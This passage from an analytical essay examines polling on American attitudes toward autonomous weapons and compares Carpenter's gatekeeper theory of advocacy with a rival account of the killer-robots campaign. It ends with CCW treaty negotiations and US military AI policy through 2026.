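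Opposition was weaker in a survey whose question did not mention killing. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos survey 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The lowest-rated use in every country was an AI-controlled defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. Americans were therefore no worse than neutral about it on average. The word "defence" probably made the system more acceptable, and "enemy units" could mean empty vehicles. Carpenter had found that swapping "robotic weapons" for "lethal robots" made almost no difference, but how a question describes the machine's actions seems to matter a great deal.

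American opinion in 2026 is thus clearest on the principle that a person should make the decision to kill. In the March poll, 73% supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI system can kill, and 12% opposed it. In the ITIF survey, 81% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision, but 35% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons. The parties differed most over who should set the limits. YouGov (2026) found that 64% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans thought AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools. The preference for human control also extends beyond weapons. Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (October 2026) that the vast majority of Americans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human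 control a priority.

### Rivals, error rates and moral objections

Later polls have supported Horowitz's finding about rivals. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries developed autonomous weapons first, support for American development rose from 39% to 53%, and opposition fell from 48% to 32%. An earlier Brookings poll, from August 2018, had a similar result, though it asked about AI for warfare in general. It found that 45% thought the United States should develop such weapons if its adversaries already were, and 25% thought it should not.

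This is a serious problem for anyone who cites polls to argue for a unilateral American ban, but less of a problem for anyone who cites them to argue for a treaty. If the Gallup and Maryland figures are both accurate, at least 27% of Americans want a treaty against the weapons and would also support building them if other countries did so first. These views are consistent, since someone can want all countries to give up the weapons without wanting the United States to do so alone.

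Evidence that the weapons make fewer mistakes has an even larger effect. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022 about a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria. Respondents had to choose between two drones for an attack on a suspected training camp, one flown by a remote pilot who would select the target and one whose computer would select it. Since both drones would kill, a general dislike of weapons could not explain the choice, which deals with Horowitz's worry about pacifists.

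Among people given no information about errors, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled among those who read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, which works out to about 13% choosing it. The odds rose another tenfold, to about 61% choosing it, among those who read that the piloted drone was slightly more likely to make that mistake. When the piloted drone was much more likely to make it, about 66% chose the autonomous drone, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

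The 7% figure doesn't mean that 93% opposed autonomous weapons, because someone with only a mild preference for a human pilot would also have chosen the piloted drone. But the results differed strikingly from one group to the next. Many respondents seem to have assumed that the computer would make more mistakes. Respondents in a separate survey of 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

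This experiment also avoids much of Carpenter's criticism of Horowitz. Sparing civilians is a humanitarian reason to prefer a weapon, and Carpenter had called it a moral argument, so people who switched to the autonomous drone because it would kill fewer civilians were still acting on conscience. About a third of respondents chose the human pilot even when they read that this put civilians at much greater risk. Some of them may not have believed the figures, but they are the respondents most likely to object to a machine making the decision, whatever the results.

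The size of that group seems to depend on how researchers ask. In 2018, Ipsos asked opponents of the weapons about their concerns, and 66% said the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Rosendorf and colleagues let people explain their choice in their own words. Among those who saw no risk figures and preferred the piloted drone, most wrote about errors and unreliable technology, and some wrote that only humans should make such decisions. People may find moral attitudes hard to put into words, as Horowitz suggested in 2016, or they may readily agree with a moral principle that had not occurred to them.

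Horowitz's later work gives more weight to morality than his 2016 article did. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two national election surveys and found that moral conviction about autonomous weapons was common. They also found that people opposed the weapons for a mixture of reasons, and that some attitudes depended on consequences, especially the protection of civilians. These findings fall roughly between the two positions of 2016.

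Most of these experiments used American respondents, and scenarios about terrorists might make any weapon look better. So Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran another experiment with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, support was highest in China, but information about the risk of errors had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

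### Informed and military respondents

Carpenter had reported more opposition among educated people, news followers and people close to the military. Recent surveys mostly measure experience of AI rather than attention to the news, and they suggest that more experience goes with less opposition. In YouGov's March 2026 poll, 39% of regular AI users expected AI to have good effects on society and 26% expected bad ones, while among Americans as a whole 16% expected good effects and 47% expected bad ones. Of those who expected good effects, 45% thought the military should be able to use AI tools however it wants, compared with 18% of those who expected bad effects.

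Jungherr and colleagues found a similar link for the autonomous defence system alone. Belief in the benefits of AI predicted approval of the system about four times as strongly as moral objections to lethal autonomy predicted disapproval. People who saw AI as risky were also slightly more likely to approve, perhaps because they feared what other countries would do with it. The two results concern beliefs about AI, and neither survey tested what people knew. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may know nothing about the laws of war or the debate over autonomous weapons. The results don't refute Carpenter's finding about news followers, but they give no reason to expect opposition to grow as people become familiar with AI.

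In 2013 Carpenter found men slightly more likely than women to oppose the weapons, but this small difference has since reversed. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, 60% of men and 62% of women were opposed, while 26% of men and 18% of women were in favour. Gallup also found in 2025 that men were more likely than women to support developing the weapons, and that support was higher among Republicans and older adults.

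Carpenter's finding about soldiers still rests largely on the 2013 poll and its handful of active-duty respondents. The March 2026 poll included 306 people from military households among its 2,200 respondents, enough to estimate military families' views with a margin of error of about 6 points, but its published results do not report their answers separately.

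## Why advocacy groups took up the issue in 2012: Carpenter's explanation and a rival one

Advocacy groups took up autonomous weapons before Carpenter ran the poll, so its results cannot explain why. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Carpenter looked for the reason in the relations among the groups.

The book's question goes back to a meeting in Cologne in December 2006. Researchers and activists there brought case histories and statistics to argue that the United Nations should pay attention to children fathered by foreign soldiers in wartime. A representative of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, argued against the idea for two days and left unconvinced. Carpenter was struck by how much more power this official of a well-connected organisation had than the people championing the cause.

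### How a cause gets onto the agenda

In Carpenter's theory, a new cause begins with norm entrepreneurs, people or small groups who promote a new moral or legal rule. They seldom have the contacts to reach governments, so they pitch the cause to a gatekeeper, a well-connected organisation whose choices strongly affect what other groups do. On weapons, the main gatekeepers were Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The gatekeeper's staff decide whether to spend limited money and time on the cause, a process Carpenter calls agenda vetting. Other groups take the cause seriously and join if the gatekeeper adopts it, but it seldom becomes prominent if the gatekeeper refuses, however hard its champions work.

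Gatekeepers consider a cause's merits, their own mandate and the political climate. Carpenter's main claim is that they also consider how the cause would affect their ties to other organisations and to the issues they already work on. The book's case of infant male circumcision shows how such ties can keep a cause from being adopted. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, activists presented circumcision as a human rights violation, but Amnesty International found it hard to adopt the issue without medical proof of harm. The World Health Organization was promoting circumcision to reduce the spread of HIV, and human rights groups were already campaigning against female genital mutilation, which many people considered much graver. A group that took up the new cause would have put itself at odds with the WHO, an important partner, and competed with the human rights groups'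 existing campaign.

Carpenter and several colleagues began collecting evidence in 2007 with a grant from the US National Science Foundation. They mapped the links between advocacy groups' websites to see which organisations were central, surveyed practitioners about the issues on the agenda, and held focus groups with officials to learn how they chose among causes. Carpenter concluded that organisations with better access to the network had more influence over how the network ranked issues.

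Such a link fits Carpenter's theory, but it could also arise if well-connected organisations waited to join a cause until it was gaining ground. Website links are also a rough measure of influence. *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) used the same method on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found that its most central member was the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The League's disarmament website mentioned killer robots 28 times and "nuclear ban negotiations" 228 times.

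The best evidence comes from the campaigns that Carpenter followed before anyone knew how they would end. Carpenter (2011), *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, used autonomous weapons as an example of an issue that campaigners had neglected, and argued that the choices of highly connected organisations helped to explain the neglect. The article came out in February 2011, so Carpenter did not devise the theory to fit the campaign's later success.

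### Autonomous weapons from 2004 to 2013

Academics were the first to raise concerns about autonomous weapons. Carpenter describes two networks of experts. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) opposed developing or deploying the weapons, while the Consortium on Emerging Technologies, Military Operations and National Security (CETMONS) tended to favour research on them, provided that engineers programmed them to obey the laws of war. Members of the two networks knew each other, and both networks wanted a public debate on the ethics of the weapons before armies deployed them widely.

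Both also wanted established groups to lead that debate. The philosopher Rob Sparrow, a founder of ICRAC, told Carpenter in 2011 that "academic research and political activism aren't the same thing" and that its members had full-time jobs. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University and another founder, said he was an academic with some access to the media and could not see himself addressing the United Nations.

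When Carpenter asked officials of established disarmament organisations about autonomous weapons in 2009, many were bemused. They pointed out that civilians in war zones faced far more serious threats and that nobody had built or deployed these weapons. One said, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." In spring 2011, no advocacy group had the issue formally on its agenda.

In Carpenter's account, this began to change when Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the ICRC, acknowledged the ethical issues in a speech in September 2011, and changed much faster after Human Rights Watch called for a ban in its report *Losing Humanity*. Within a month of the report, nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee. Thirty groups came to a conference in London before the public launch. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, who interviewed several of the campaigners, describe some steps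 that Carpenter's short accounts leave out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Sharkey begins calling for an international code of conduct |
| March 2008 | Richard Moyes, a campaigner against cluster bombs, expresses interest in a ban |
| 2009 | Sharkey, Sparrow and two other academics found ICRAC |
| 8 September 2011 | Kellenberger discusses autonomous weapons in a speech in San Remo |
| October 2011 | The issue appears in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch |
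| 5 March 2012 | Article 36 calls publicly for a ban |
| 17 November 2012 | Seven groups meet in New York and agree to form a coalition |
| 19 November 2012 | Human Rights Watch publishes *Losing Humanity* |
| 23 April 2013 | The coalition launches in London |

Carpenter gives two dates for the start of the academics' efforts. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter wrote that ICRAC had been raising concern since 2004, but ICRAC was not founded until 2009. In a short essay about the book, Carpenter wrote that ethical attention began between about 2007 and 2009. Sharkey's first calls and Sparrow's article "Killer Robots" both date from 2007, so 2007 is the safer starting date, though individual academics may have voiced concern earlier. Counting from 2007 also shortens the time that advocacy groups ignored the issue to about four years, from the more than seven that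 Carpenter gave.

Sources give different starting dates for the campaign because it formed privately before it launched. The same essay has Human Rights Watch launching it in 2012, while Carpenter's Duck of Minerva preview of the book gives the London launch of April 2013. The founders met before *Losing Humanity* came out, so they were not reacting to its publication, although Human Rights Watch was one of them and some of the others may have known what the report would recommend.

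### The rival account

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, and Breen, a former student there, agree that some organisations have more influence than others. But they think gatekeepers often follow others, and that much of the leadership comes from a few professionals who move between organisations.

Kellenberger's speech was hardly a call to action. He discussed cyberwarfare and drones before autonomous weapons, said that nobody had yet turned autonomous systems into weapons, and asked his audience to consider that such weapons might harm fewer civilians. He said their ability to meet the law's requirements would depend on the quality of their sensors and programming, which seemed to favour regulation over a ban. Carpenter claimed only that the speech made the issue respectable to discuss, and it could have done that without urging anyone to act. But neither cyberwarfare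 nor drones caught on among disarmament groups after the same speech, so a mention by the president of the ICRC was clearly not enough.

Article 36 then became the first organisation to call for a ban. Moyes had founded it in 2011 with Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the campaign against cluster bombs. Nash said the two couldn't find an existing organisation that would let them work on any weapon that needed attention. In 2008 Moyes had found little support from his employer for a campaign on autonomous weapons, so he is an example of a professional who got around a reluctant employer by starting a new organisation.

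According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, Human Rights Watch acted soon after Article 36's announcement because it wanted to control how campaigners framed the issue and who worked on it. The founders of a coalition choose its goal and then invite others to endorse it. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch described the New York meeting similarly, saying that the groups there agreed on the goal, made themselves the steering committee and planned to bring in other organisations afterwards.

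The goal was familiar to them from the campaign against landmines, which began in 1992 and demanded a complete ban on humanitarian grounds. Many of the same people then made the same demand about cluster bombs. Wareham had worked on both campaigns, as had Steve Goose, who edited *Losing Humanity*. Goose was married to Jody Williams, the landmine campaign's best-known organiser, who commented extensively on the report's draft. Seven of the eight groups on the steering committee in April 2013 had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who had been. Wareham credited Williams with coining the term "killer robots", but Sparrow had used it as a title five years before the report, so at most Williams chose it for the campaign.

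A ban suited these people's skills. To campaign for regulation, they would have had to argue about degrees of autonomy and robot programming, subjects that ICRAC's members understood better. Wareham told the researchers, "We don't do arms control", and called her organisation's work humanitarian disarmament.

### Which account fits the facts

Old working relationships explain who joined the coalition, and how quickly, better than Human Rights Watch's prestige does. Several members of the steering committee had never worked on autonomous weapons, and one campaigner from another organisation said she had joined because she knew the people involved from the landmine campaign. The rival account also describes the role of the ICRC more accurately. The ICRC did not lead the call for a ban on autonomous weapons. It had not led the call for a landmine ban either, and endorsed one only in February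 1994, more than a year after that campaign began.

Carpenter's theory better explains the years of failure. Academics with expertise and media access failed to persuade the established groups, and even Moyes, an insider, could not interest his own organisation. Article 36's call for a ban did not produce a coalition by itself. One formed eight months later, with Human Rights Watch as a founder. Human Rights Watch was also one of the six founders of the landmine campaign, so the ICRC's late arrival there does not show that gatekeepers were unimportant. The campaign against nuclear weapons is harder for Carpenter to explain, since two other organisations launched it in 2007 without waiting for Human Rights Watch or the ICRC.

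The claim that Human Rights Watch was racing to control the issue has the weakest support. Wareham said that staff passed the October 2011 memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency", a period that includes the seven months after Article 36's announcement. It is also unclear whether Human Rights Watch had to defeat a demand for regulation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write that ICRAC wanted regulation, but Carpenter writes that it had been calling for a ban. If Carpenter is right, Human Rights Watch adopted the academics' own demand, and a contest over framing isn't needed to explain why.

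Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also argue that new campaigns start when old ones free up staff and money. This fits the cluster-bomb campaign, which followed the landmine treaty, better than it fits the campaign on autonomous weapons. By November 2012, the cluster-bomb treaty had been in force for more than two years, and many of the same groups were busy with campaigns on nuclear and explosive weapons.

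Carpenter had answered a version of this argument in 2013. A reader of the preview on Duck of Minerva asked whether the issue had risen because drones were in the news or because the cluster-bomb campaign had ended. Carpenter replied that network ties do not always outweigh other explanations, and that many of those other factors matter through the connections people draw between issues. Drones were a separate issue, for example, but the link people saw between drones and autonomous weapons helped explain where in the network the new issue took hold.

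The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because almost anything that influences a gatekeeper can be redescribed as a relation between issues or people. Neither account clearly explains why campaigners preferred autonomous weapons to depleted uranium munitions, a puzzle Carpenter raised. Depleted uranium munitions would have suited the landmine method better, since critics said they had harmed the health of thousands of people.

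The reviewer for E-International Relations called Carpenter's book "an invaluable addition" to research on public policy and human security, but noted that it examined relations among individuals without revealing the interests that shaped their decisions. The reviewer also asked why some dramatic events put an issue on the agenda and others do not. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen help explain those interests by treating campaigners as people with careers and with skills to use. Their evidence is compatible with much of Carpenter's theory. The most likely explanation is that veterans of earlier campaigns supplied the goal and most of the members, while Human Rights Watch, where some of those veterans worked, supplied the influence that the academics and Article 36 lacked.

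### From the agenda to treaty talks

The issue reached the UN agenda soon after these groups took it up. Within a year of *Losing Humanity*, states had agreed to discuss the weapons under the CCW, which the academics had not persuaded them to do in the years before. But the CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a rule, and a campaign that is good at attracting attention may still fail to get a treaty.

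Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen thought the landmine method would make a treaty harder to get. Without victims, campaigners could not use the personal stories that had helped them before. The campaign also lacked a rich government to sponsor it. By November 2018, 28 countries had called for a ban, and 26 of them were associated with the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. Many of these countries saw the weapons less as a humanitarian problem than as a way for advanced militaries to increase their lead. Money was also short because three weapons campaigns were competing for the same funders.

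Carpenter was more hopeful. The CCW's 2021 review conference produced little more than an agreement to keep talking, but Carpenter's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, in World Politics Review, argued that this outcome would help the campaign. Campaigners used the CCW to find friendly governments, which could then negotiate a separate treaty under their own voting rules. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs had done this after one failed review conference each, in 1996 and 2006. Carpenter predicted that the next time governments met about a treaty, "it won't be in Geneva", but they continued to meet there.

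The CCW's latest three-year mandate for talks ended in September 2026, when its expert group adopted a report. The United States and Russia had weakened the report, according to Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). At the review conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The CCW has 128 parties.

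Løvold describes how the proposal became weaker during the last night. Its supporters gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a binding addition to the convention, and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, they were still asking to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the wording was that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of either. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, though the specific objections he reports from that night are Russian.

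States have until 2028 to finish the instrument and could still make it binding, but only if nobody objects. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year.

American policy had meanwhile moved further from what campaigners wanted. Human Rights Watch reported that a January 2026 Pentagon memo seemed to drop an earlier rule requiring operators of autonomous weapons to keep a suitable degree of control over decisions to use force. According to Hiebert (2026), in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the Pentagon also told officials in the memo to remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI, and it foresaw using AI agents in "kill chain execution",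 the steps from finding a target to striking it. The United States had endorsed a non-binding plan for responsible military AI in 2024 but refused to sign the next one. China, which had not endorsed the 2024 plan, also refused.

Congress showed some interest in limits, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a committee vote in July. But in the autumn Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

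After the November conference, Løvold concluded, as Carpenter had after the previous one, that governments wanting a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW. They would need a government willing to host and pay for the talks, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster bombs. The seven countries that proposed negotiations in 2026 are obvious candidates, but they wanted to hold them within the CCW.

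A separate treaty would probably not include Russia or the United States. Carpenter argues that the bans on landmines and cluster bombs changed the behaviour even of countries that never signed them, by stigmatising the weapons. But as Carpenter acknowledged, the harm from autonomous weapons was still more speculative, which makes a stigma harder to create.
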